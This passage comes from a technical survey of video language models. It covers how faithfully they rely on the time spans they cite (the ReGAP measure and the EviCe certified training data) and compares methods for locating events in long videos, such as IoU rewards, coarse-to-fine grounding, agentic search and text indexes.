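Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.90 after a random deletion and 0.60 after the cited span is deleted. The log-odds are 2.20 and 0.41, a gap of 1.79. If the model's typical confidence is 2.2, ReGAP is 1.79/2.2, or 0.81.

A ReGAP of zero means losing the cited span hurts no more than losing other footage. At a ReGAP of 1, losing the cited span typically cuts the probability of the answer to about 0.5. A negative ReGAP means other footage matters more, presumably because the model got its answer there. On ordinary videos, a ReGAP near zero doesn't prove that the model ignored the cited span. For example, the model could read a game's score in the cited span but, if that footage is removed, read it from the same scoreboard a minute later.

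The idea comes from research on whether a language model's written reasoning really explains its answer. Researchers delete the passage a model gives as its reason, or alter its reasoning, and check whether the answer changes. ReGAP adds the random deletions as a control.

Two other studies show why a control is necessary. AlHamidi, Khanbayov and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Sensitivity Is Not Repairability*, scrambled the frames that a video agent had retrieved, and the agent's answer changed 64% of the time. But it also changed 35% of the time when they reran the agent's final steps on the intact frames. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Evidence*, trained a model to lose confidence when they altered the frames showing an event. Without a control in the training objective, the model's confidence fell about two thirds as much when they altered other frames.

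Shu and colleagues tested ReGAP by replacing the spans Qwen2.5-VL-7B cited with spans of their own. The score was above 1 when the span matched the inserted clip, fell as they moved the span away, and turned negative once the span and clip no longer overlapped. Separately, people rated how well the spans cited by six models matched the part of the video that shows what the answer describes. These ratings put the models in almost the same order as ReGAP did. However, they measure whether a model cites a suitable place, not whether it used the footage there.

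### Ten models compared with their backbones

The table gives the results on ReliaNeedle. The last column is a simpler measure, the share of answers that change when the cited span is deleted minus the share that change when a random segment is deleted. The first two rows are the backbones, Qwen3-VL-4B for Open-o3-Video-v2 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B for the other models.

| Model | Answers correct | R@0.3 | ReGAP | Extra answers changed (points) |
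|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.2% | 46.0% | 0.598 | 24.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 57.4% | 55.5% | 0.711 | 45.3 |
| VisionCoach | 65.8% | 62.3% | 0.468 | 22.3 |
| VideoChat-R1.5 | 61.7% | 47.1% | 0.438 | 24.3 |
| VideoChat-R1 | 52.6% | 46.8% | 0.375 | 20.1 |
| Open-o3-Video | 66.8% | 42.9% | 0.271 | 12.4 |
| Video-Thinker | 54.1% | 17.5% | −0.011 | 0.4 |
| Video-o3 | 67.3% | 64.7% | 0.611 | 30.1 |
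| LOVE-R1 | 58.5% | 67.1% | 0.493 | 25.2 |
| Conan | 60.0% | 19.6% | 0.240 | 11.0 |
| VideoZoomer | 64.3% | 7.7% | 0.195 | 10.1 |
| Open-o3-Video-v2 | 65.5% | 77.4% | 0.597 | 30.4 |

Video-o3 is the only model with a higher ReGAP than its backbone, and the difference is too small to mean much. Most of the models answer more questions correctly than their backbones without relying more on what they cite.

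The count of nine out of ten depends on dividing each model's log-odds gap by its confidence. VideoChat-R1.5's average gap is 2.86, more than twice its backbone's 1.15, but its typical confidence is also much higher (6.52 compared with 1.92), which lowers its ReGAP to 0.438. Without the division, seven of the eight models with published figures would score above their backbone.

Shu and colleagues argue that the division is needed because log-odds move more in a very confident model. That is reasonable, but the result reverses without the division, so it needs support from another measure. Counting changed answers provides some, since it doesn't involve confidence. On that count, eight of the ten models are below their backbones, but the difference is statistically clear only for Open-o3-Video, Video-Thinker, Conan, VideoZoomer and Open-o3-Video-v2. VideoChat-R1.5 is practically tied with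 its backbone, and Video-o3 is clearly above its own.

Jin and colleagues also found no clear difference between VideoChat-R1 and its backbone. Using 30-second Charades-STA clips, they measured how much each model's confidence in the correct time span depends on the frames showing the event.

A low score on ReliaNeedle can also come from poor temporal grounding. Unless a model guesses, it needs the inserted clip to answer correctly, so if it cites the whole clip, deleting that clip should lower its accuracy. Of the five clear cases, Video-Thinker, Conan and VideoZoomer cite the wrong place at least 80% of the time. Their citations are misleading, perhaps mainly because the times are wrong.

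When Shu and colleagues looked only at questions where the cited span reached a temporal IoU of 0.3, all ten models still had a lower ReGAP than their backbones. Those that started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored from 0.384 to 0.863, compared with 0.945 for the backbone. This suggests that grounding doesn't fully explain the lower scores, although the comparison again depends on dividing by confidence, and each model is scored on a different set of questions.

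Open-o3-Video-v2 looks like the best example of a model with better grounding whose answers depend less on the times it cites. It finds the relevant clip far more often than its backbone, yet removing the cited span changes fewer of its answers. However, the backbone gave a readable span for only 519 of the 725 questions, compared with 705 for Open-o3-Video-v2, and the measure excludes questions without one. The backbone may have failed to give readable spans for the questions that were hardest for it, which would exaggerate the difference.

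### The case of Video-Thinker

Video-Thinker has the lowest score, −0.011 compared with 0.598 for its backbone. Deleting the span it cites changes barely more of its answers than deleting a random segment does, so this result doesn't depend on how confidence is handled.

The model's developers, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), reported much better grounding in *Video-Thinker*. The model's R@0.3 was 79.3%, twice the backbone's 39.5%, on held-out videos from datasets also used for training. On ReliaNeedle, the model scored 17.5%. Its reinforcement learning rewarded only correct answers and the right output format, so the training did not directly teach it to keep its times accurate on unfamiliar videos.

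However, part of the drop may come from how Shu and colleagues read the model's output. Video-Thinker can cite several segments in one response, but they used only the first. For the backbones, they used everything from the earliest cited time to the latest. If Video-Thinker's first segment gives context and its second contains the evidence, the test deletes the wrong footage. They don't report how often Video-Thinker cited more than one segment.

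### Training on evidence that isn't needed

Shu and colleagues trace the weak reliance partly to training data. They repeated the deletion test on four datasets that developers have used to train these models, again with questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered correctly. The last row shows results for EviCe, a dataset they built to fix the problem.

| Training data | Still correct after random deletion | Still correct after deleting the evidence |
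|---|---|---|
| NExT-GQA | 97.3% | 90.8% |
| CG-Bench | 95.4% | 89.4% |
| Video-Thinker-10K | 93.8% | 81.9% |
| Seeker-173K | 98.3% | 83.5% |
| EviCe | 94.9% | 13.6% |

In the first four datasets, the labeled evidence is rarely needed to answer the questions, so a model can learn to produce the labeled times and the correct answer separately.

EviCe kept a question only if two large models from different families each answered it correctly from the full video, correctly from the evidence span alone, and incorrectly with the span removed. The paper calls this certification. In a 20,000-example mixture of existing training data, only about 2,000 examples passed.

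They then wrote software to find evidence spans for ordinary video questions and certified those spans in the same way, producing EviCe's 20,000 examples. The table shows Qwen2.5-VL-7B's results on ReliaNeedle after training on different data.

| Training data | Examples | Answers correct | R@0.3 | ReGAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2% | 46.0% | 0.60 |
| Existing mixture | 20,000 | 58.2% | 61.3% | 0.44 |
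| Random part of the mixture | 2,000 | 57.0% | 46.6% | 0.48 |
| Certified part of the mixture | 2,000 | 57.2% | 46.8% | 0.75 |
| New spans without certification | 20,000 | 57.9% | 60.0% | 0.42 |
| EviCe | 20,000 | 59.4% | 68.1% | 1.07 |

The two sets of 2,000 examples give the best evidence that certification matters. Grounding and answer accuracy were nearly the same with both sets, but ReGAP was 0.75 with certified examples and 0.48 with random ones, a difference that better grounding can't explain.

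Further training on the certified EviCe data also raised ReGAP for two existing models, from 0.44 to 0.99 for VideoChat-R1.5 and from 0.49 to 1.20 for LOVE-R1. Training on the same amount of uncertified data lowered both scores.

These gains are partly to be expected, because certification and ReGAP use almost the same test. Both delete a span and check whether the answer stays the same. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's improvement on ordinary videos is more informative. *Video-Oasis* (Lim, Shim and colleagues, 2026) provides a test set of about 11,000 questions from 14 existing benchmarks, excluding those that models can answer without seeing the images or knowing their order. After training on EviCe, the model's accuracy on this set rose from 29.8% to 34.2% and its ReGAP from 0.09 to 0.41.

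### Rewarding answers or rewarding times

Many temporally grounded reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several responses to each question and training favors those with higher rewards. Shu and colleagues compared a reward for correct answers with one for overlap between the cited and true time spans. They applied the rewards to models already trained on a third of EviCe's worked examples, and also tried the answer reward on models without that training. The table gives ReGAP on ReliaNeedle, with answer accuracy in brackets.

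| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | GLM-4.1V-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.598 (57.2%) | 0.613 (60.0%) | 0.656 (53.9%) |
| Answer reward only | 0.166 (64.1%) | 0.686 (67.6%) | 0.845 (62.2%) |
| Worked examples only | 1.066 (57.2%) | 1.145 (63.3%) | 1.331 (57.5%) |
| Worked examples, then answer reward | 0.862 (61.2%) | 1.095 (64.3%) | 0.797 (60.7%) |
| Worked examples, then overlap reward | 1.147 (60.8%) | 1.225 (64.0%) | 1.090 (58.9%) |

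After the worked examples, rewarding correct answers lowered ReGAP in all three models, probably because this reward also favors responses with a correct answer and the wrong span, which trains the model to disregard the span. Rewarding overlap raised ReGAP in the two Qwen models and lowered it in GLM, though by less than rewarding correct answers did.

Without the worked examples, the answer reward sharply lowered ReGAP in Qwen2.5-VL-7B but raised it in the other two models. The paper's statement that rewarding answers erodes reliance therefore applies mainly to models that have already learned to rely on their spans. The answer reward alone gave the highest accuracy in all three models, so a developer who cares only about correct answers might reasonably choose it, even though the citations would be less trustworthy.

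In *VideoSEAL*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern in agents that search long CG-Bench videos. During training with rewards for final answers, accuracy rose steadily, but the share of searches that reached the annotated evidence grew much more slowly. This measure doesn't show whether an agent's answer depended on what it viewed.

Rewarding a model for accurate times doesn't guarantee that it relies on the footage at those times either. Jin and colleagues tested four models trained with overlap rewards to locate events in Charades-STA clips. The models scored 12 to 20 points higher on R@0.5 than their backbone, but their confidence in the correct span depended no more than the backbone's on the frames showing the event. The outcome may differ from the Trento result because these models were not first trained on certified examples. The tasks also differ, since here the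 time span is itself the answer.

### Correcting the cited span

ReGAP tests whether a model's answer depends on the footage in the cited span, but not whether it depends on the citation. To test the effect of the citation, Shu and colleagues took ReliaNeedle questions for which every model in a comparison had cited the wrong span, replaced the cited span with the correct one, and let the model continue to an answer. They edited the time in the written reasoning for models that answer in one pass, and changed the segment being rewatched for models that rewatch parts of the video.

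| Model | Answers in one pass (128 questions) | Rewatches segments (103 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Existing model | +1.6 points (Video-Thinker) | +3.4 points (Video-o3) |
| Reinforcement learning on EviCe without worked examples | +5.6 points | +10.7 points |
| Worked examples, then overlap reward | +22.6 points | +21.4 points |

The correction fixed a net total of about 29 of the 128 answers for the best one-pass model, compared with about two for Video-Thinker. The test covers only two of the ten existing models and fairly few questions, but gaps of this size are unlikely to be due to chance.

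Video-o3's result shows that the two tests measure different things. The model had the highest ReGAP of the ten, so its answers depend on footage in the spans it rewatches. But when it chose the wrong segment, giving it the right one barely helped. Video-o3 keeps the full video in its input, so it may use or fail to use the relevant frames regardless of which segment it picks.

A system can be forced to use the segment it selects. Gong and colleagues did this with two agents, EVA and VideoMind, by limiting them to an assigned span. On CG-Bench videos with a median length of 26 minutes, replacing the agents' own choice of span with the annotated one raised accuracy by 12.5 and 13.4 points. Better times can therefore help existing systems, even though Video-Thinker and Video-o3 gained less than four points. However, an agent restricted this way can't fall back on the rest of the video if it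 picks the wrong span.

Better grounding during training also helped only when the model relied on it. Shu and colleagues added as many as 10,000 training examples of locating described events, with no reward for answers. Accuracy on the Video-Oasis questions rose from 34.7% to 36.8% in the model previously trained on worked examples. The model trained without them didn't improve, and its ReGAP fell from 0.15 to 0.11.

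### Longer videos and larger models

ReliaNeedle makes the evidence fairly easy to find. The inserted clip takes up 16% of the video on average, compared with about 0.2% for a typical event in ExtremeWhenBench's hour-long videos. Like the clips inserted into V-STaR's longer videos, it may also stand out from the surrounding footage.

ReGAP would need more frames to work on hour-long videos. With 128 frames from a 76-minute video, most nine-second spans contain no frame. Deleting such a span would remove little or nothing, so the score would be close to zero even for a model that normally relies on the spans it cites.

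For longer footage, some evidence comes from an agent that AlHamidi and colleagues tested on questions from LVBench, a benchmark of long videos. Scrambling the retrieved frames changed the agent's answers 29 percentage points more often than rerunning it did, so on average its answers depended on those frames. But 293 of its 568 correct answers came from searches that missed the annotated evidence entirely. In those cases, the agent may have found other valid evidence or guessed.

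All the models that Shu and colleagues tested for reliance have between 4 and 9 billion parameters, and most belong to the Qwen family. ReGAP also requires the probability of each answer option, which companies often don't provide for their proprietary models. Counting changed answers would avoid that problem, but no one seems to have published such counts for the newest Gemini or GPT models. Shu and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions, though they suggest ways to adapt ReGAP to open-ended answers, such as using the probability of the whole answer text.

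## Which methods improve timing on long videos?

Reinforcement learning and coarse-to-fine search improve timing on videos averaging up to about eight minutes. For videos of an hour or more, several systems now search the footage in steps and answer more questions correctly, but their developers rarely measure timing accuracy. Seo and Kim are an exception. They paired CLIP with Qwen3.5-9B and reached an mIoU of 0.354 on 76-minute videos.

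### Rewarding overlap with the true span

Time-R1, an open model built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, learned temporal grounding through reinforcement learning with temporal IoU as the reward. Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Aware Reasoning Optimization for Video Temporal Grounding*, describe the training roughly like this:

1. The model receives a video and a query and writes a group of different responses. Each contains some reasoning and then a start and end time.
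2. Software scores each response by the temporal IoU of its span with the labeled one, and adds a reward if the response follows the required format.
3. Software compares each score with the average for the group.
4. Training makes the above-average responses more likely and the below-average ones less likely.

The comparison in step 3 gives each response an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

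Suppose an event lasts from 100 to 109 seconds and the model's four responses are 103–115, 90–120, 110–119 and 2,500–2,509. Their IoUs are 0.40, 0.30, 0 and 0, which average 0.175. Training favors the first two spans because they score above the average. It discourages the other two equally, although the third starts one second after the event ends and the fourth starts about forty minutes after.

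If every response misses the event, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing about where to look. This should be uncommon on 30-second clips. But Qwen3.5-9B's answers had almost no overlap with the event for 80% of the queries in ExtremeWhenBench, so training this way on hour-long videos would probably waste many examples.

The alternative is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the labeled times digit by digit. If the label is 2.9 seconds, an answer of 3.0 counts as wrong, even though the IoU is almost the same. *TimeLens* compared the two approaches on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table shows mIoU on the corrected datasets and relative training time, where 1.0 is about four hours on eight GPUs.

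| Training | Relative time | Charades (30 s) | ActivityNet (135 s) | QVHighlights (150 s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 32,000 examples | 1.0 | 47.4% | 39.9% | 52.0% |
| Supervised, 100,000 examples | 2.4 | 48.6% | 39.7% | 49.0% |
| IoU reward, with written thinking | 1.9 | 42.7% | 41.2% | 57.8% |
| IoU reward, no written thinking | 1.0 | 48.3% | 43.1% | 56.7% |
| Supervised, then IoU reward without thinking | 2.9 | 50.1% | 42.7% | 55.9% |

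With equal training time, training with the IoU reward and no thinking beat supervised fine-tuning by 0.9 to 4.7 points. Adding a supervised stage beforehand nearly tripled the training time and left the average about the same.

*TimeLens* also found that training on harder examples gave better results, up to an average difficulty of about 0.75. The researchers defined an example's difficulty as 1 minus the model's IoU on it before training. Scores peaked after only about 2,500 examples and then got worse, so the researchers stopped training when the reward leveled off.

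The recipe didn't transfer directly to the newer Qwen3-VL-8B. Reinforcement learning alone didn't improve the model, probably because it had already received similar training and its responses to the same query were too alike. Adding a short supervised stage solved this, and the resulting model, TimeLens-8B, gained 6 to 7 points of mIoU on each dataset.

These are sizable gains, but most of the training videos last less than four minutes and the test videos average 108 seconds. Better timing on short videos also didn't help with questions about long ones. Video-MME is a general question-answering benchmark whose long videos average 41 minutes. On those videos, TimeLens-7B answered 54.1% of questions correctly, compared with 55.1% for the model it was built from.

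### Is written reasoning worth keeping?

*TimeLens* concludes that written thinking is unnecessary for temporal grounding. Training without it took about half the time and gave better results on two of the three datasets. When the model wrote out its thinking, the text got shorter during training and became simple descriptions of the scene. The paper's explanation is that most queries in these datasets test perception, and that people also locate such events without much reasoning.

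Zheng and colleagues found that Time-R1 did about equally well whether they trained and tested it with or without reasoning, and that only 8.3% of its reasoning traces on Charades-STA contained a timestamp. They took this as a reason to improve the reasoning instead of dropping it, and developed a two-stage method called TaRO.

In the first stage, Gemini-3-Pro writes timed captions for each training video. Software puts a random subset of them in order and presents them as the beginning of the model's own reasoning, which the model continues before giving a time. The model is then trained to imitate the responses that scored above the group's average, so it learns which captions help to locate the event and which distract.

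In the second stage, the model writes all its reasoning itself and can earn an extra reward when that reasoning depends on the right frames. Software shuffles the frames in a three-second window around the true start and another around the true end, then checks how much less probable the same reasoning becomes:

$$d = \overline{\log p}(\text{reasoning} \mid \text{original video}) - \overline{\log p}(\text{reasoning} \mid \text{shuffled video})$$

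A response earns an extra 0.3 if its drop is larger than the group's average and its span has a temporal IoU above 0.7. Without the IoU condition, a model could earn this bonus for confidently describing the wrong event. When Zheng and colleagues lowered the IoU threshold to 0.3, R@0.5 on Charades-STA fell from 64.8% to 61.8%.

TaRO was then tested on two datasets of longer videos that it had not been trained on. TACoS contains cooking videos that average about six minutes, and Ego4D NLQ contains first-person videos that average about eight. A typical Ego4D query asks where the camera wearer put something.

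| Model | Built from | TACoS R@0.3 | TACoS R@0.7 | Ego4D R@0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoChat-R1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.6% | 6.2% | 3.8% |
| Time-R1 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 36.8% | 7.9% | 6.5% |
| TaRO | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 37.9% | 8.6% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | – | 38.6% | 20.4% | 5.1% |
| TaRO | Qwen3-VL-8B | 52.3% | 22.5% | 13.8% |

TaRO raised Qwen3-VL-8B's R@0.3 by 13.7 points on TACoS and 8.7 on Ego4D. The baseline had none of TaRO's training, so these gains don't isolate the effect of better reasoning. Time-R1 is a fairer comparison because it used the same base model and the same 2,500 training examples. TaRO beat it by only 1.1 points on TACoS and 1.7 on Ego4D, so most of the gain over the baseline could come from the IoU reward.

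The gain on TACoS also shrinks to 2.1 points at R@0.7. TaRO seems to help Qwen3-VL-8B find the right region more often, but not to place many more boundaries precisely. On Ego4D, 86% of the model's answers still have an IoU below 0.3.

Another test by Zheng and colleagues partly reconciles the two papers. They had the trained TaRO model (the version built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B) answer without writing any reasoning. R@0.5 stayed at 64.8% on Charades-STA, and fell from 39.8% to 38.9% on ActivityNet Captions and from 69.4% to 67.9% on QVHighlights. So the reasoning seems to be useful mainly during training, and a developer who only wants times for short clips could leave it out when running the model.

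Reasoning might matter more as videos get longer. In both papers, it helped most on QVHighlights, which has the longest videos of the three datasets. But those videos last only two and a half minutes, and neither paper compared the two approaches on TACoS or Ego4D. Reasoning that includes times also lets a viewer check the steps, although Zheng and colleagues saw cases where TaRO identified the right moments in its reasoning but contradicted them in its final answer.

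### Choosing a segment, then refining

Both models so far take in the whole video once and give a time. Coarse-to-fine grounding instead finds the rough location first. *Universal Video Temporal Grounding with Generative Multi-modal Large Language Models* describes such a system, called UniTime, built on Qwen2-VL-7B. It samples two frames per second and works as follows:

1. If the video has more than 1,024 frames (about eight and a half minutes), software splits it into clips of that length.
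2. Software divides each clip into 16-second segments and places one text timestamp before each. The model picks the segment that matches the query.
3. If there were several clips, the model chooses again among the segments it picked from them.
4. The model receives the chosen segment in more detail, with a timestamp before every frame, and gives the start and end.

The extra precision comes from the last step. UniTime can process about 16,000 visual tokens per input. That allows roughly 16 tokens per frame for an eight-minute video, but up to 512 per frame for a single 16-second segment, which has only 32 frames. A 76-minute video would need nine clips in step 2 and then at least two more passes.

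The paper tested what each part adds on Ego4D NLQ, after training on that dataset. A single pass over the video gave an R@0.3 of 14.3%. A second, closer look at the region the model first predicted raised it to about 18%. Asking for a segment instead of an exact time in the first pass raised it to 24.8%, probably because the low-detail frames in that pass can show roughly where an event is but not exactly when it starts.

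Longer segments make it easier to choose the right one, but leave more footage to search in the last step.

UniTime also does fairly well on datasets it wasn't trained on, with an R@0.3 of 50.1% on TACoS and 14.7% on Ego4D. TaRO, which uses a newer base model, gets nearly the same scores. We can't tell from this comparison which approach is better, because UniTime was trained on more than a million queries, many about first-person videos, and TaRO was trained on 2,500.

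The longest videos in the paper's timing tests, from CG-Bench, average 28 minutes. UniTime's mIoU on them was 11.6%, about twice what Chen and colleagues measured for GPT-4o but only a third of the human score. When Qwen2-VL-7B was given 32 frames from the span UniTime predicted, instead of 32 from the whole video, its answer accuracy rose from 33.9% to 40.3%. With spans from TimeSuite, a weaker grounding model with an mIoU of 2.1%, accuracy fell from 33.9% to 32.5%.

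### Letting the model decide what to watch

Coarse-to-fine grounding follows the same steps for every query. In agentic video search, the model chooses the steps itself. Active Video Perception, the method from Wang and colleagues, uses a multimodal model in three roles:

- **The planner** decides what to look for, which part of the video to inspect, and at what frame rate and resolution. If the question gives no hint about the time, it starts with a quick, low-resolution pass over the whole video.
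- **The observer** watches that part and lists what it finds, with a start and end time for each item.
- **The reflector** reads the list and rates its confidence that the evidence is sufficient. At 0.7 or above, it gives the answer. Otherwise it notes what is missing, and the planner tries again, for up to three rounds.

One question is where a monument called Tombstone first appears on screen in a clip about a German woman. The first round scanned the video at one frame every two seconds and narrowed the search to 1:00–1:10, but the reflector rated the evidence insufficient. The second round sampled those ten seconds at two frames per second and a higher resolution, and located the monument in the upper left of the background.

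Wang and colleagues tested the method on LVBench, whose 103 videos last about an hour each. With Gemini-2.5-Pro in all three roles, it answered 74.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 67.4% for the same model without planning or reflection. Most of the gain came from the first planned round, which raised accuracy to 72.6%. A second round raised it to 74.6%, and allowing five rounds instead of three didn't help.

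The quality of the observer mattered most. When the weaker Gemini-2.5-Flash filled every role, switching only the observer to Gemini-2.5-Pro raised accuracy by 8.0 points. Switching the planner and the reflector instead raised it by 3.8 points.

Wang and colleagues also report that their method averaged 145 seconds and 133,000 input tokens, compared with 791 seconds and 1.07 million tokens for Deep Video Discovery, an agent that first captions the whole video. But captioning accounts for 637 of the 791 seconds, and a system could reuse the captions for later questions about the same video. Without that step, the two methods take about the same time per question.

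These results all measure answer quality and efficiency. The only test of timing is the method's rubric score on MINERVA, and the output format the method requires may have raised that score.

Google brought the same general approach to its own models in September 2026. Doshi and Lučić (2026) presented it in *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* as a way to improve accuracy and lower costs. The model decides what to watch and at what speed, and whether to use the frames, the audio or the transcript (Gangwar, 2026, *Gemini now analyzes your videos more accurately, and at a lower cost*). The mode first became available to developers using Gemini 3.7 Flash, 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite.

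Gangwar reports that the method uses up to 88% fewer tokens and is up to 7% more accurate. An hour of video with audio takes about 342,000 tokens at Gemini's default settings, so an 88% reduction would cut that to about 41,000.

Neither figure measures timestamp accuracy. A model can answer more questions correctly without citing more accurate times, as OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol did compared with GPT-5.2 on VideoZeroBench. Gangwar also mentions "sub-second accuracy" but cites no test comparing Gemini's times with labeled ones. Meng and colleagues measured a score for Gemini-3.7-Flash, but it can't substitute for that test because they gave the model the full video.

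### When the first guess is wrong

Any method that narrows the search can narrow it to the wrong part of the video. Suppose a system can use 768 frames from a 76-minute video. It uses 256 for an overview and the other 512 for the six minutes that look most promising. If those minutes contain a nine-second event, the system gets about 13 frames of it. If the event is elsewhere, all 512 frames miss it, and there is only about an even chance that the overview caught it. Spacing all 768 frames evenly across the video would have guaranteed at least one frame of the event.

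Later rounds may not correct the mistake. The next plan depends on the model's output from the previous round, so if the model picked a similar scene instead of the event, it may zoom in further on that scene. The search would also end there if the reflector gave that scene a high confidence rating.

Meng and colleagues' results on VideoZeroBench suggest that this is a real problem for small open models. Letting VideoChat-R1.5 zoom in on parts of a video over three rounds raised its answer accuracy by one to two points, but the share of questions with both a correct answer and an accurate time stayed at zero. When Qwen3-VL-4B had to locate the evidence first and then answer from it, its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 7.0%.

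That drop is only four questions out of 500, so it may be chance. The lack of any improvement is more informative, though there was little room for improvement because Qwen3-VL-4B answered only 11.6% of questions correctly even when Meng and colleagues showed it exactly the right segments.

Locating the evidence first did help on CG-Bench, where UniTime chose the span, probably in part because Qwen2-VL-7B otherwise received so few frames. Its 32 frames from a 28-minute video were about 52 seconds apart, so it would have missed most of the 20-second events. On VideoZeroBench, Qwen3-VL-4B already received a frame about every two seconds, so narrowing the search gave it less new information and could still cut out the evidence. UniTime is also a specialized grounding model, while Qwen3-VL-4B had to rely on the times it predicted itself.

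Some newer agents can search again after a wrong first guess. In *VideoDispatch* (2026), CLIP compares a short description with every second of the video and returns the four best matches. Later searches skip any moment within five seconds of a frame already returned, so even repeating the same description produces new candidates. The agent in *Rethinking Video Agents* (2026) can trigger another scan of the whole video, at one frame per second with audio, if the event isn't in the clips it inspected. Both options require extra frames, and the agent has to detect that its first guess was wrong before using either.

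### Searching text instead of video

Rewatching days of footage for each question is impractical. *VideoJSON* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that converts the video to text once and then searches the text. A model processes each minute of video at one frame per second, along with a transcript of the speech, and writes a record in JSON, a standard format for structured data. The record contains a detailed caption and lists of people, objects, places and events, with each event's start and end in seconds.

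A language model answers each question by writing short programs that search the records. For "What did I usually do after dinner this week?", one program could find when each dinner ended, and another could print the records that follow. The model reads the output and decides what to search for next, using at most 30 model calls per question.

The system did well on questions about footage recorded over days or weeks. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash writing the programs, it scored 59.8% on a week of footage from the MM-Lifelong benchmark. MAGIC-Video, an earlier system that builds a much more complicated index, scored 35.0% with the same model.

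On EgoMemReason, another benchmark of this kind, VideoJSON answered 52.2% of questions correctly overall. The best earlier result was 39.6%, from Gemini-3-Flash with frames as input. Active Video Perception got 34.0% with the same Gemini model, so its gains on hour-long videos evidently don't carry over to footage this long.

Questions about the order of events are the closest of these to a test of timing. VideoJSON got 86% of them right, and the best earlier system got 44%. The improvement is unsurprising, because a program can sort timestamps. But a system can put events in the right order even if each time is off by several minutes, and Guo and colleagues score only the answers, so their results don't show how accurate the times are.

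The records could supply times, since each event has a start and an end. The accuracy of those times depends on the captioning model, which processes each minute separately. A nine-second event has a 15% chance of crossing a minute boundary, and two records would then each describe part of it.

The captioning model also writes the records before anyone asks a question, so it can leave out a detail that later matters. This seems to have been a minor problem on these benchmarks, since letting the agent watch parts of the video changed the average score by less than 1.5 points. It also more than doubled the cost per question. Missing details would probably be a bigger problem on VideoZeroBench, where an answer may depend on a jersey number that is visible for a moment.

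### Comparing the methods

The table lists the longest videos on which each method's own developers tested it, by average length where they report one.

| Method | Longest videos tested | Main cost | Timing measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeLens-8B | 2.5 min | Training, then one pass per query | Yes |
| TaRO | 8 min | 14% more training time per step than with the IoU reward alone, then one pass per query | Yes |
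| UniTime | 28 min | Training, then several passes per query | Yes |
| Active Video Perception | about 1 hour | 145 s and 133,000 tokens per question | Only with a rubric, on 12-minute videos |
| Gemini's agentic mode | not reported (Gangwar mentions multi-hour videos) | Up to 88% fewer tokens than before | Not in the reported figures |
| VideoJSON | days to weeks | Captioning every minute once, then up to 30 model calls per question | No |

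The methods whose timing accuracy has been measured need training and have mostly been limited to short videos. Methods for longer videos mainly use existing models unchanged, so a developer can adopt them more easily and switch to a better model when one comes out. But a developer who needs reliable times from an hour-long video has little evidence for choosing among them.

Combining the approaches seems promising because they address different errors. An agent or a text index could find the region, and a model trained with an IoU reward could then set the boundaries within a clip of the length it was trained on. Seo and Kim showed that this two-stage approach can work even using CLIP for the search, but they didn't use a model trained specifically for temporal grounding in the second stage.

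Researchers could test the agents directly with existing methods. Active Video Perception already records a start and end time for each piece of evidence, and ExtremeWhenBench has 2,273 queries with labeled times. Running the method on all of them would take about 300 million input tokens, based on its average token use on LVBench.
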